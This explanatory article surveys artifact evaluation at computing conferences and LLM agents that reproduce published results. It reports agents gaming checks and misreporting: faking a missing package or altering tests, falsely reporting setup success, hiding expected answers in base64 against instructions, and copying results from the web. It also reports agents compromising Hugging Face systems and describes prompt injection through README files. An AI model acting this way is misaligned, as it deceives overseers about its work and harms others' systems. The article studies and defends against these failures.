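# Automated artifact evaluation: using LLM agents to reproduce computing research from a paper and its released code

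## Artifact evaluation at computing conferences

Artifact evaluation is a check that many computing conferences run on the code and data behind their papers. Volunteers download the released artifacts, try to run them, and compare the output with the paper's results. Papers that pass carry one or more badges on their first page.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many of these conferences, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for a study or that the study generated. *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results* (Beyer and Winter, 2025) lists software tools, experiment scripts, raw and processed data, documentation and proofs as examples. An artifact usually comes as a code repository or a downloadable archive with a README, a text file that explains how to install and run it.

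Ordinary peer review largely does not examine this material. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that reviewers traditionally judge whether a paper's conclusions make sense without checking whether the data behind them is real. This leaves room for honest mistakes and, occasionally, fraud.

### From SIGMOD 2008 to a routine step

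SIGMOD, a leading database conference, made an early attempt at such a check in 2008. About a month after the paper deadline, authors uploaded their code, data and instructions, and a small committee re-ran the experiments. Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues report in *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008* that 288 of the 436 submitted papers came with code, although acceptance did not depend on it. The committee concentrated on the 78 accepted papers. It repeated all the experiments in 29 of them, some in 14 and none in 10. Another 24 came with a reason for not taking part, such as confidential data, and one came with neither code nor a reason.

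Several authors had already lost code or data by the time the committee asked for it. Another package failed at first, partly because its authors had sent the wrong version, but later ran in full.

Artifact evaluation began in roughly its present form in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. Andreas Zeller, the programme chair, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run it. In *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences*, one of the organisers complained that ignoring artifacts allowed sloppiness and, in extreme cases, dishonesty, and that it penalised people who took trouble over their implementations. To reassure authors who found the idea too radical, the organisers admitted only papers that had already been accepted, so the new committee could not influence which papers got in. Many conferences still evaluate artifacts after acceptance, though some formal-verification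 conferences now accept a paper about a tool only if its artifact passes.

The practice then spread field by field. Stoica's *Artifact Evaluation* dates its arrival in programming languages to OOPSLA 2013, in security to WiSec 2017 and in computer systems to SOSP 2019. Beyer and Winter counted twenty conferences in software engineering and programming languages that had adopted it by 2023. Machine learning is the large exception. D'Elia and colleagues note that, as of 2025, its conferences had no such process and relied on separate efforts such as the ML Reproducibility Challenge.

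### How an evaluation runs

OOPSLA 2026 follows a typical procedure. Its *Call for Artifacts* allows authors to submit an artifact once their paper has been accepted or needs only minor revision. They place the artifact at a stable address with a DOI, a permanent identifier. The organisers advise them to list every claim in the paper, with the part of the artifact that supports it and the steps to check it. Their strongest recommendation is that authors test their instructions on a fresh machine.

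Reviewers work in two phases. In the first, called "kicking the tires", they install the artifact and run a small test, ideally in about half an hour. If something breaks, they tell the authors, who can fix it right away. Reviewers do not continue with an artifact they cannot install. In the second phase, they run the commands that the authors supplied and compare the output with the paper's claims. The organisers ask authors to keep this phase to a few hours. When an experiment takes days, authors provide smaller inputs instead, and the reviewers may never see the full results.

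POPL, another programming-languages conference, gave its 2024 reviewers a list of questions. Before installing anything, a reviewer identifies the paper's central contribution, finds the figures and tables that support its claims, and decides how much deviation would be reasonable. The reviewer then checks whether the installation worked, whether it needed significant changes, and whether the output agrees with the paper.

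The process is designed to be cooperative. POPL's organisers aimed for an acceptance rate near 100% and told reviewers not to penalise an artifact for early errors. At EuroSys, a computer-systems conference where D'Elia and colleagues chaired the evaluations from 2021 to 2025, every artifact submitted for the most basic badge received it. About 42% of accepted papers had no badge because their authors never entered the process, so readers can infer little about the quality of the code from a missing badge.

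Artifact evaluation leaves authors and committees little time. In the autumn cycle of EuroSys 2025, authors had 13 days after being notified about their paper to submit an artifact, and the committee then had 20 days to reach a decision, down from 60 in the first cycle, in 2021.

### What the badges certify

ACM defines five badges in three categories. The summary below follows the criteria used at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. The organisers base these criteria on ACM's 2020 policy.

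| Badge | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact sits permanently in a public archive with a DOI. It need not work. |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The artifact has adequate documentation, contributes to the paper's main results, is as complete as is reasonable, and runs. |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The artifact meets the Functional criteria, and its documentation and structure are good enough for others to adapt it. |
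| Results Validated: Reproduced | Another person or team obtained the main results, using at least some of the authors' artifact. |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Another person or team obtained the main results without the authors' artifact. |

The three categories are independent, so a paper can hold badges from any combination of them, but it can hold only one of Functional and Reusable. An artifact can in principle count as Available even if it partly contradicts its paper.

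The last two badges depend on how ACM distinguishes repeatability, reproduction and replication. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. Reproduction means that a different team gets it with the original setup, which in computing amounts to running the authors' own artifact. Replication means that a different team gets it with software and data that it developed independently. Until 2020 ACM used "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that its Publications Board had swapped them to match other sciences. Badges from before mid-May 2020 keep the old meaning, so a "Replicated" badge on a 2018 paper means what ACM now calls reproduction. Conferences still use the terms loosely. OOPSLA's organisers offer the Results Reproduced badge when the committee can "replicate" the paper's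 claims, and the SIGMOD "repeatability" experiment was reproduction in today's terms.

An ordinary evaluation cannot earn a paper the Replicated badge, because the reviewers use the authors' artifact. The ETAPS organisers also urge care with Reproduced. ACM defines it in terms of a "subsequent study", which may be more than a committee can manage in a few weeks. Systems conferences have a more practical definition in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*. The committee awards Results Reproduced when it obtains results consistent with the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance, on the authors' setup or a comparable one.

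An artifact can earn a Functional or Reusable badge without anyone regenerating every table in the paper. Functional requires that the scripts run. D'Elia and colleagues report that many venues, including EuroSys, ask only for a minimal working example, and that committees mostly award badges after evaluating some of a paper's experiments. Reusable also requires better documentation and a design that others can build on, but no further check of the numbers. POPL was stricter and required reviewers to ask whether the artifact supports all the evaluated claims in the paper.

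Even researchers who study artifact evaluation disagree about which badge an artifact should get. While developing a scoring guide for human and automated reviewers, two of the researchers behind *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently reviewed 24 artifacts and chose the same badge for only 54.2% of them. They disagreed partly about whether the Functional badge requires full reproduction or just a representative run.

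From 2021 to 2025, EuroSys artifact evaluation committees awarded 161 Available badges, 136 Functional badges and 75 Results Reproduced badges. Only the Results Reproduced badge shows that someone checked a paper's numbers, and it covers just the main results.

### The labour involved

A EuroSys reviewer generally evaluates one to three artifacts, and each artifact receives about three reviews. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) cites a figure of eight to ten hours to evaluate a single artifact, which is often longer than it takes to review the paper.

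Demand for artifact evaluation is rising. EuroSys authors submitted 22 artifacts in 2021 and 45 in 2025. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (Muttakin, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports that 47 papers at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) included a link to an artifact in 2015 and 213 did in 2024.

The EuroSys committee reached 98 members in 2025, against an average of 64 over the five years. D'Elia and colleagues, who ran it, attribute its size to an "astonishing" number of volunteers, and they had only half of the members serve in each of that year's two cycles. With three reviews each, the 45 artifacts needed 135 reviews, fewer than 1.5 per member. Beyer and Winter recommend three reviews per artifact and three artifacts per person, and at that load 45 people would have been enough. Wu and colleagues, however, present the 98 as the number of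 people the process required, and go on to call manual evaluation unsustainable.

The 98 is thus weak evidence of a shortage. The total effort is still considerable. At eight to ten hours each, 135 reviews would take about 1,100 to 1,350 hours for a few dozen papers at one conference.

Committees also struggle to retain experienced people. Only 11 members of the 2024 committee returned in 2025, and chairs usually serve for a single edition. Some artifacts need graphics processors or custom test-beds that reviewers lack, so their only option may be to log in to the authors' machines. D'Elia and colleagues worry that this compromises the objectivity of the check.

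### How often released artifacts still work

A badge records what a committee saw on one occasion. The files tend to remain available afterward, at least when authors use a proper archive. Beyer and Winter cite a survey in which links still worked for 675 of 676 papers with both an evaluated artifact and an Available badge, and for 1,032 of 1,148 papers with neither.

Running the files is harder. In an early large study, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting examined 601 papers from eight ACM conferences and five journals. According to AcaWiki's *Repeatability in computer systems research*, they asked whether the code would run out of the box. D'Elia and colleagues describe the results as decidedly mixed, since the two often could not find, compile or run the software with reasonable time and effort.

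In the first version of their paper on Artisan, their agent for reproducing published results, Baek and Pradel write that the original findings were reproduced for only 14 of 100 ICSE papers with artifacts. The figure comes from Muttakin and colleagues and needs some explanation.

Muttakin and colleagues began with all 1,372 research papers that ICSE published from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 1,085 linked to an artifact, 941 of the artifacts were still accessible, and 796 contained something to execute. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 from these, spread across the years. The first author, a developer with more than twelve years' experience, spent about 500 hours trying to run them. The second author spent another 150 hours on the failures and got one more to run partially. They generally gave up on an error after four hours.

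Forty of the artifacts ran fully, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run. Only 13 of the 40 worked without modification. Fourteen of the 40 gave results that matched the paper, which is the figure Baek and Pradel quote.

Few of the remaining 86 contradicted their papers. Besides the 36 that never ran, 13 produced no usable output. For about 17 more, the researchers could not tell whether the output agreed with the paper, because the authors had not provided reference results or had not explained how to read the output. Another 16 matched in part. That leaves about four artifacts out of 100 whose output matched nothing in the paper. The figure of 14 is therefore a fair measure of how much two skilled outsiders could confirm from the released artifacts, but a poor estimate of how many ICSE papers are wrong.

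Age explains only some of the failures. All four sampled artifacts from 2015 and 2016 failed, and eight of the eleven from 2021 ran fully, but only seven of the 22 from 2024 did. Documentation seems to matter more. Muttakin and colleagues looked for five things: a project overview, system requirements, installation steps, execution steps and a way to validate the results. They found that 85.7% of artifacts with all five ran, compared with none of the artifacts that lacked all five.

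The SIGMOD committee had done much better in 2008, repeating everything in 29 of the 53 accepted papers it tested. Its members had recent code and could write to the authors when something broke, whereas Muttakin and colleagues worked from the documentation, up to a decade later. The two samples come from different fields, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how artifacts decay with age. It does suggest how much an evaluation depends on help from the authors, which an agent working alone on an old artifact doesn't have.

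### Agents, scaffolds and containers

Reviewers spend much of their time reading instructions, running commands, interpreting error messages and trying again. Researchers have begun to automate this work with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next step until it finishes or runs out of budget. An agent evaluating an artifact might open the README, install a missing library, start the experiment and look for the cause if it crashes, much as a committee member would.

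The scaffold is ordinary software that surrounds the model and makes this loop possible. It runs the model's commands, returns the output to the model, stores the instructions and any memory of earlier steps, and stops the run at a set limit of time or money. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

Agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment that holds a program together with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it behaves much the same on another machine. Most people build containers with Docker. One 2015 artifact in the ICSE sample needed Ubuntu 12.04, a 2012 version of the Linux operating system. Muttakin and colleagues could not obtain a machine that ran it, so they recreated it in a container.

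Isolation also protects a reviewer's computer from damage by a malfunctioning artifact, which is partly why OOPSLA's organisers recommend containers or virtual machines (complete simulated computers). It gives the same protection against an agent that types the wrong command. However, containers do not remove every difference between machines, and the organisers warn that a Docker image does not automatically work on every platform.

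Baek and Pradel argue that a badge is too coarse because a paper can have one even when parts of it are impossible to reproduce. They give their agent one table at a time and ask it for a reproduction script, a program that regenerates the table and can be run later by anyone without the agent. Other researchers ask for a number or a rating instead, but the task is similar. The agent receives a paper, a named result in it and the address of the artifact, and must produce evidence of whether the artifact regenerates that result.

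## Fetching an artifact and making it run

Before an agent can regenerate a table, it has to download the artifact, find the program that produces the result, install its dependencies and get it running on an unfamiliar machine. Most obstacles arise at this stage. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 25 sessions in which a researcher used an agent to reproduce a result from a published paper. They counted 122 obstacles that delayed the work or forced a workaround: 74 during setup, 40 while the code was running and 8 while the agent was extracting or reporting the result. They used a language model to help search the logs and included small obstacles in the count, whereas the researchers who ran the sessions noted only 30.

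The agents overcame most obstacles by themselves. In all 25 sessions, the agent obtained the code, created the environment and prepared the data without help, and in 23 it also installed the dependencies alone. The papers were favourable cases, though, because each had publicly downloadable code and data, and the researchers expected the computation to take less than 45 minutes.

The same paper re-examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents run the code of published papers and answer questions about the output. Many of the examples below come from its logs.

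### Downloading the files

A paper usually gives the address of a web page about the artifact, and the agent has to find the files behind it. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), the published version of Baek and Pradel's paper on Artisan, describes a failed attempt to download an artifact from Zenodo, a public archive for research files. The agent guessed a download address from the page's address, but the guessed address did not exist. Zenodo returned a web page reading "Page not found", which the agent saved as a ZIP file. The download appeared to have worked until the agent tried to unzip the file.

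Artisan now has a download routine, so the agent doesn't have to guess how to fetch an artifact. The agent supplies the artifact's address, and the routine gets a list of files from the archive and downloads any it doesn't already have. It then looks for files whose names begin with "README", including files inside ZIP and TAR archives. The routine works with Zenodo, Figshare and GitHub. Baek and Pradel report that it saves the agent several steps, which helps because they allow only 30 per task. They did not test Artisan without the routine, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

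Agents cannot recover files that have disappeared. When Nadgir and colleagues checked the 45 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench, they found four that no agent could solve, including one that needed a dataset whose URL no longer worked.

Sometimes the files exist but the program can't reach them. In another CORE-Bench task, the data folder contained symbolic links (pointers to files stored elsewhere) that led to a directory from a different agent run, so the folder was effectively empty. The fault seems to lie with the test setup, not the paper's authors. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the links with correct ones and completed the task. GPT-5.4, in the same scaffold, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition.

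### Finding the right script

A good README lists the command that produces each result. Without that list, the agent has to search the code. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must report which group of patients had the highest median value of a particular heart measurement. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, GPT-5.4 searched one folder level too few and missed the script it needed. It then took a group name from the text of an unrelated notebook that used a different dataset. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, the same model found and ran the script.

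Searching also uses up the agent's limited steps. Artisan reached its step limit on four of the tasks that no agent in Baek and Pradel's comparison could solve. In those four runs, it used 55% of its steps to read and search files without running any of the artifact's code.

Clear instructions help only if the agent follows them. One of the researchers in the 25 sessions said the agent could have saved over half an hour by installing the version of R (a statistics language) specified in the README.

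### Installing dependencies

Research code depends on other people's packages, which depend on further packages and on system libraries. The combination that worked on the authors' machine may be hard to reassemble a few years later, because newer, incompatible versions have replaced some parts.

Agents can respond differently to installation problems, as one CORE-Bench task shows. Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds on the task, which involves an R program for comparing drugs. In CORE-Agent, a package that connects R to Java would not load, even after the agent installed Java's development tools. The agent switched to a simplified calculation that skipped a preprocessing step and got the wrong answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, R's curl package would not compile because some header files were missing. The agent wrote its own version of the analysis, with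 different preprocessing, and also failed. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, the agent resolved the version conflicts, downgraded one package, patched the released code for the newer version of R, and ran the full pipeline, which gave the correct answer.

Agents can also lose time on packages they don't need. Another task requires a result from a figure about the sharing of political news. The artifact mentions the R package bsts, but the figure does not depend on it. Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode tried to compile Boom, a large package that bsts requires, and ran out of time. In Claude Code, the same model traced the figure to two scripts, ran only those, and finished without bsts. An agent that starts from the requested result can often avoid much of the installation.

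### Repairing paths and versions

After the packages are installed, the program may still rely on details of the authors' computer. The script for the heart measurement contained hard-coded file paths that the agent had no permission to use. GPT-5.4, running in Codex CLI, redirected the input and output to its own working directory and left the rest of the script unchanged.

A less obvious fault came up in a task that used PyTorch, a machine learning library. The program started 16 worker processes to load data, and these communicated through Unix sockets. The operating system limits a socket's file path to 108 bytes, but the agent's working directory was nested so deeply that the path was too long, and the program crashed. Agents in three scaffolds found the cause and set the number of workers to zero, so the main process loaded the data. This may slow the program down, but it shouldn't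 alter the method under test.

Old code often needs older software. To reproduce one social science paper, an agent had to go back to R 4.0.3 after newer versions repeatedly failed. If the old software is no longer practical to install, the agent has to adapt the code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to build SILT, a data-storage system from 2011 that used features since removed from a programming library. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translated the old calls into modern ones, changed eight other files and got the system to run. GPT-5.4-Mini made simple text substitutions, could not finish and reported partial success.

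### Working within a time limit

An agent has to judge whether a silent command is working or stuck. *You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) describes ExecutionAgent, a setup agent developed for ordinary software projects. When a command runs for more than five minutes, ExecutionAgent's scaffold shows the model the output so far. The model can then wait another five minutes, type input the program is asking for, or stop the command.

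Agents can also run out of time. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved the socket problem and computed the right value, but reached its 45-minute limit before submitting the answer. Some experiments take far too long for any such limit. In one of the 25 supervised sessions, the agent estimated that training 40 models would take more than ten days, so it stopped to ask the researcher, and they switched to models that were already trained.

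### Why runs fail

Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 CORE-Bench runs, covering ten combinations of model, settings and scaffold on 39 tasks. Fifty-six runs failed, and the researchers used a language model to assign each failure a main cause.

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
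| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout from a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** | **20** | **26** | **56** |

Timeouts and dependency failures account for 23 of the 56. The true share of setup problems is probably higher, because some runs that end with a wrong number may have gone wrong during setup. For instance, the agent that couldn't load the Java package went on to compute the wrong thing.

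The columns are not a fair ranking of the scaffolds. OpenCode and CORE-Agent each had 117 runs, while the others had 78 each. CORE-Agent also had five hours per task, while the rest had 45 minutes, which may explain why it had so few timeouts. GPT-5.4 accounted for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in the same scaffold.

### Fixing the authors' code or rewriting it

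When the released program won't run, the agent can fix the specific fault or write its own program from scratch. Nadgir and colleagues found that targeted fixes succeeded 95.2% of the time (n=269) and rewrites from scratch 67.8% of the time (n=59). Codex CLI, which had the fewest failures, used targeted fixes in 82% of its runs, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent.

The comparison doesn't show that agents would do better if they rewrote less, because the strategies were not assigned at random. An agent may well try a fix first and start a rewrite only when the fix fails. The rewrites would then include many of the hardest cases, and their success rate would be lower even if rewriting were the best option left.

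The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at the 26 tasks on which some runs used fixes and others used rewrites. The gap was almost the same, at 96% against 68%, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from the tasks alone. But the runs still differed in model and scaffold, and a weaker agent might both rewrite and fail more often. A proper test would randomly assign the same agent, at the same point of failure, to fix or to rewrite.

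A better reason to prefer fixes is that a reproduction is meant to test the authors' own artifact. If an agent writes its own analysis, getting the right number shows little about whether the released code works, and a wrong number may be due to a fault in the new code. The instructions for the 25 supervised sessions allowed the agent to change versions, file paths and settings, but not a script's scientific logic.

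Wang and colleagues found that agents read the logs or changed the command after 52.9% of failed commands in successful runs, compared with 36.3% in unsuccessful runs, where they more often waited or retried. These responses may not have caused the success, since easier errors are also easier to diagnose.

### Agents built for setup

Researchers have also studied setup as a task in its own right. In 2024, Ben Bogin and colleagues published SUPER, an early benchmark that tests whether agents can set up and run tasks from research repositories. CORE-Bench appeared the same year, and version conflicts were then among the most common reasons agents failed its hardest tasks.

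ExecutionAgent takes an arbitrary software project and tries to run its test suite, the checks that its developers wrote for their code. It first asks a language model for current guidelines on the project's programming language, reads any scripts that the developers use for automatic testing, and searches the web for installation instructions. It then works in a loop, making up to three attempts of up to 40 commands each. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong for use in the next one. The scaffold accepts the result only if the agent has produced a file that builds a container, an installation script and a record of the test results.

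Bouzenia and Pradel tested ExecutionAgent, an LLM agent that builds a project and runs its tests, on 50 projects in 14 languages. It ran the tests of 33. The numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests differed from the developers' records by 7.5% on average. Projects took an average of 74 minutes and cost an average of $0.16 in model fees. All 50 were popular projects with recent activity, whereas many research artifacts receive no maintenance after publication.

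Repo2Run (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) prevents failed commands from affecting the final environment. A command that fails halfway may still have changed files or packages. The agent can carry on and eventually get everything working, but then nobody can rebuild the environment from the successful commands alone, because it also depends on what the failed ones changed. Repo2Run therefore saves a snapshot of the container before each command that might change it, and restores the snapshot if the command fails. At the end, it converts the successful commands into a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds a container.

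Hu and colleagues tested Repo2Run on 420 Python repositories created in 2024. Every Dockerfile built without errors, and 361 of the resulting environments (86.0%) could run the repository's tests, compared with 38 for SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent. But an environment counted as a success whether the tests passed or failed. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that the released version of Repo2Run applies an even weaker check, which is only whether the testing tool can load and list the tests.

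Two projects from late 2026 try to make the process more systematic. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) presents Graph2Env, which keeps a graph of what a repository requires and what is already in place, and generates the build script from it. *EnvAgent* (2026) uses ordinary software for routine operations and language models for decisions that vary between repositories. It also notes that a container can build and start but still be wrong, for example if missing optional packages cause some tests to be skipped silently.

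### Setups that only look finished

DeployBench is the closest of these efforts to artifact evaluation. Wang and colleagues assembled 51 tasks from research artifacts published between 2008 and 2025. The agent gets the paper, the code and a new virtual machine with almost nothing installed, not even graphics drivers. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a single pass through the training data, and checks for the expected output. Wang and colleagues' own setup scripts pass on all 51 tasks.

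Five models from the first half of 2026, all in the same scaffold, solved between 7.8% (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) of DeployBench's tasks. These figures are far below Repo2Run's 86%, but the two aren't directly comparable because DeployBench starts from a barer machine, includes older code and requires that an actual experiment runs.

The agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and in 60 of those it also reported success. In a task involving AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the authors' library, tested it on a toy model and declared the setup complete. It never installed another package that the paper's experiment needed.

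Wang and colleagues blame the agents' poor judgement about when their work is finished. The instructions may have contributed, because they called for a simple check of the setup, such as a small demo, and ruled out running the full experiments. An agent has a clearer target when it knows which table it must regenerate.

A more serious problem arises when an agent invents a missing part. In a project report from Uppsala University, Matter built small repositories that required a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake version of the package or altered the tests. Two setup systems, Repo2Run and the newer SetupX, usually faked the package and recorded most of the runs as successes. SetupX faked it in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt.

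Matter then built a simpler agent that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. None of its 16 runs produced a fake. The samples are small and the repositories artificial, but the remedy is easy to add, and an agent evaluating artifacts needs a way to report that an artifact cannot run.

Some stand-ins are harmless. When an R package would not install in the CORE-Bench task about drugs, GPT-5.4 replaced it with a small stand-in containing the one definition needed to load the data, then ran the authors' full pipeline and got the right answer. A stand-in like this is acceptable if it doesn't affect the result, but readers can judge that only if the agent discloses it.

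### Running strangers' code in isolation

An artifact contains code written by people the evaluator doesn't know. Running it, or even installing its packages, gives that code the same access to the machine as the agent. It could delete files, read stored passwords or contact other computers.

The text in an artifact poses a further risk when a language model reads it. An agent is supposed to follow the installation instructions in a README, but it can't reliably distinguish them from instructions planted there for another purpose. It might mistake an instruction to upload a file to some address for an installation step. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

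The agent can also cause harm without any prompting from the artifact. Matter cites a case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The usual precaution is to run both the artifact and the agent's commands in an environment that holds nothing valuable, and to discard it afterward. Heye and colleagues, in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), have their agent set up security artifacts in a container. A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives stronger protection. Wang and colleagues give their agents full administrator rights, but only on a separate cloud machine for each task. They note that more capable agents may make it easier to run unsafe research code.

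Passwords and access keys, including the language model's API key, should stay outside the environment. Network access is harder to restrict because the agent needs it to download packages and data. Evaluators can allow connections only to approved archives and package servers, or cut the connection once installation is complete. Such limits would also have stopped GPT-5.4 from looking up the paper's results when it found an empty data folder.

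## Turning a running program into the reported table

Once an artifact runs, the agent still has to obtain the numbers printed in the paper. A research program may write dozens of files, and only a few are used for a given table. The agent has to find out which command and settings produced each cell, and how the authors then averaged, filtered, rounded or otherwise processed the output.

*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this goes wrong with social science code. One script may build a dataset that another needs, with no note of which to run first. If the second script runs too early, it may crash, or it may finish and give the wrong output. Some scripts display a figure on the screen without saving it. A regenerated table may also have extra rows or different labels, so someone has to match it to the printed one. In the paper's system, an agent edits copies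 of the original scripts so that every result is saved to a file.

Authors can spare the agent most of this work. The artifact of *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make programs faster, includes one script that rebuilds every figure and table from stored measurements. The script then compares all 54 output files with recorded checksums (short codes that change if a file changes). The documentation lists the script behind each output.

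Baek and Pradel wrote their own scripts to regenerate 60 tables from software engineering papers. A single command was enough for only six of the tables. Half of the scripts needed 57 or more lines of code. Many had to combine several commands and rearrange the output, and some had to repair outdated or faulty artifact code.

### What Artisan receives and returns

Baek and Pradel designed their agent, Artisan, for this step. It takes the paper, one of its tables and the artifact's address, and produces a reproduction script that should do everything from running the artifact to laying out the finished table. The script may call the artifact's programs, put them in the right order, or fix the ones that no longer work. If the artifact already includes a command that generates the table, the script can just call it.

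Anyone who doubts a number or rating from an agent has to read a long log of the agent's actions to check it. If the agent fails, the most likely cause is the agent itself. A script is better evidence because readers can check how it computes its numbers.

*A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs' Understandability* (Zid, Zampetti and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 209 paid developers could modify different styles of Python code. Baek and Pradel's reference script for one of the study's tables has three core lines. The first starts a container, the second runs the study's R program inside it, and the third copies out a text file that the program has just written. A reader can check in a minute or two that the numbers come from a new run.

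Such a script still depends on files that other people control. This one uses a container image tagged "latest", so the image's owner can change its contents without changing the name. If the image disappears, the script stops working.

### Hiding the target

Artisan needs a description of what the table looks like, but an agent given the numbers may reuse them. During development, one agent had instructions not to embed the expected table in its script. It embedded the table anyway in base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string, and had the script decode it.

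Artisan replaces each digit in a table's results with a question mark before giving the table to the agent. In a table from the paper on ScType, a program-analysis tool, a count of 15 annotations becomes "??" and a count of one warning becomes "?". The row and column labels remain to show what the agent should compute, and the number of question marks indicates the rough size of each answer.

The agent can still find the original numbers in the paper's text or in the authors' stored output files. A separate check, the method judge, is supposed to reject scripts that copy these numbers.

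### Two tools and thirty steps

The agent has two tools. The bash tool runs any command a person could type into a terminal, and the agent uses it to read files, start experiments and write the script.

The format tool arranges raw output in the layout of the printed table. Baek and Pradel added it because agents would run the right experiment, submit output in the wrong layout and then rerun the experiment without noticing the problem. The tool sends the masked table and the program's output to a language model, which fills in the question marks. For ScType, the output is a log with lines such as "Annotation count: 6", and the model has to put the 6 in the right cell.

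A language model can give different answers to the same request, so Artisan stores each answer and reuses it when the input is identical. A reproduction script that uses this tool for its last step needs either the stored answer or access to a model to run elsewhere, even if the experiment itself needs neither.

Each command uses one of the agent's 30 steps, and so does each submission of a script.

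### Checking a submission

When the agent submits a script, a program called the output judge runs it in a fresh container. Packages or files left over from the agent's earlier attempts therefore can't make a faulty script appear to work. The run has one of four outcomes:

- Static error: the script is missing from the expected place or has a syntax error.
- Runtime error: the script starts but fails along the way.
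- Mismatched results: the script finishes, but at least one number differs from the target.
- Success: the script finishes and all the numbers match.

After an error, the agent receives an error message and can try again, which catches simple mistakes. In one run, an agent submitted a script without testing it, and the script used syntax that the standard version of awk, a text-processing language, doesn't accept.

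After a mismatch, the agent gets the table back with the correct numbers visible and the wrong ones still masked. Baek and Pradel illustrate this with a table from Drosos and colleagues' study of Python dependencies, which counts resolved and unresolved function calls. A script produced the right number of resolved calls, 7,799,929, but gave 168,482 unresolved calls instead of 260,249. The feedback showed the first number in full and the second as "???,???". The judge masks every digit of a wrong number, even those that are correct, like the second digit here.

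A script with no mismatches goes on to the method judge. If it passes there too, Artisan returns it as the final answer.

### A worked example: adjusted p-values

Table 5 in the paper by Zid and colleagues shows how this feedback can help. Developers in the study modified short programs, some of which used Python's map, reduce and filter functions, which apply an operation across a list, while others did the same job with ordinary code. The table reports a regression that relates task success to the type of code and three facts about the developer. Each term has a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as strong an association if the term had no real effect.

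Researchers who test many terms will find some low p-values by luck. Among 20 tests of effects that do not exist, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment raises the p-values to compensate. If researchers then accept every result with an adjusted value below 0.05, on average no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false.

To make the adjustment, one sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by *m* and divides it by its rank. This can leave a smaller p-value with a larger adjusted value than the next one in the list. To prevent that, each adjusted value is the smallest result found at its own rank or any higher rank:

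adjusted *p*(*i*) = the minimum of *m* × *p*(*j*) / *j* over all *j* ≥ *i*

The paper prints a z value (the estimate divided by its standard error) for each term. These z values are enough to recalculate the raw p-values and then adjust them. The table below lists the five terms by rank.

| Term | z value | Raw p-value | Rank | p × 5 ÷ rank | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the developer uses these functions | −1.60 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
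| Intercept (the baseline) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| Previously approved tasks | −0.29 | 0.77 | 3 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary code instead of map, reduce or filter | −0.23 | 0.82 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Student | −0.09 | 0.93 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The last column matches the p-values in the paper, and Zid and colleagues state in their methods that they used this adjustment. But the R program in their artifact records the p-values for this table before adjusting them, so its recorded output contains the raw values. Only the raw value for students matches the paper.

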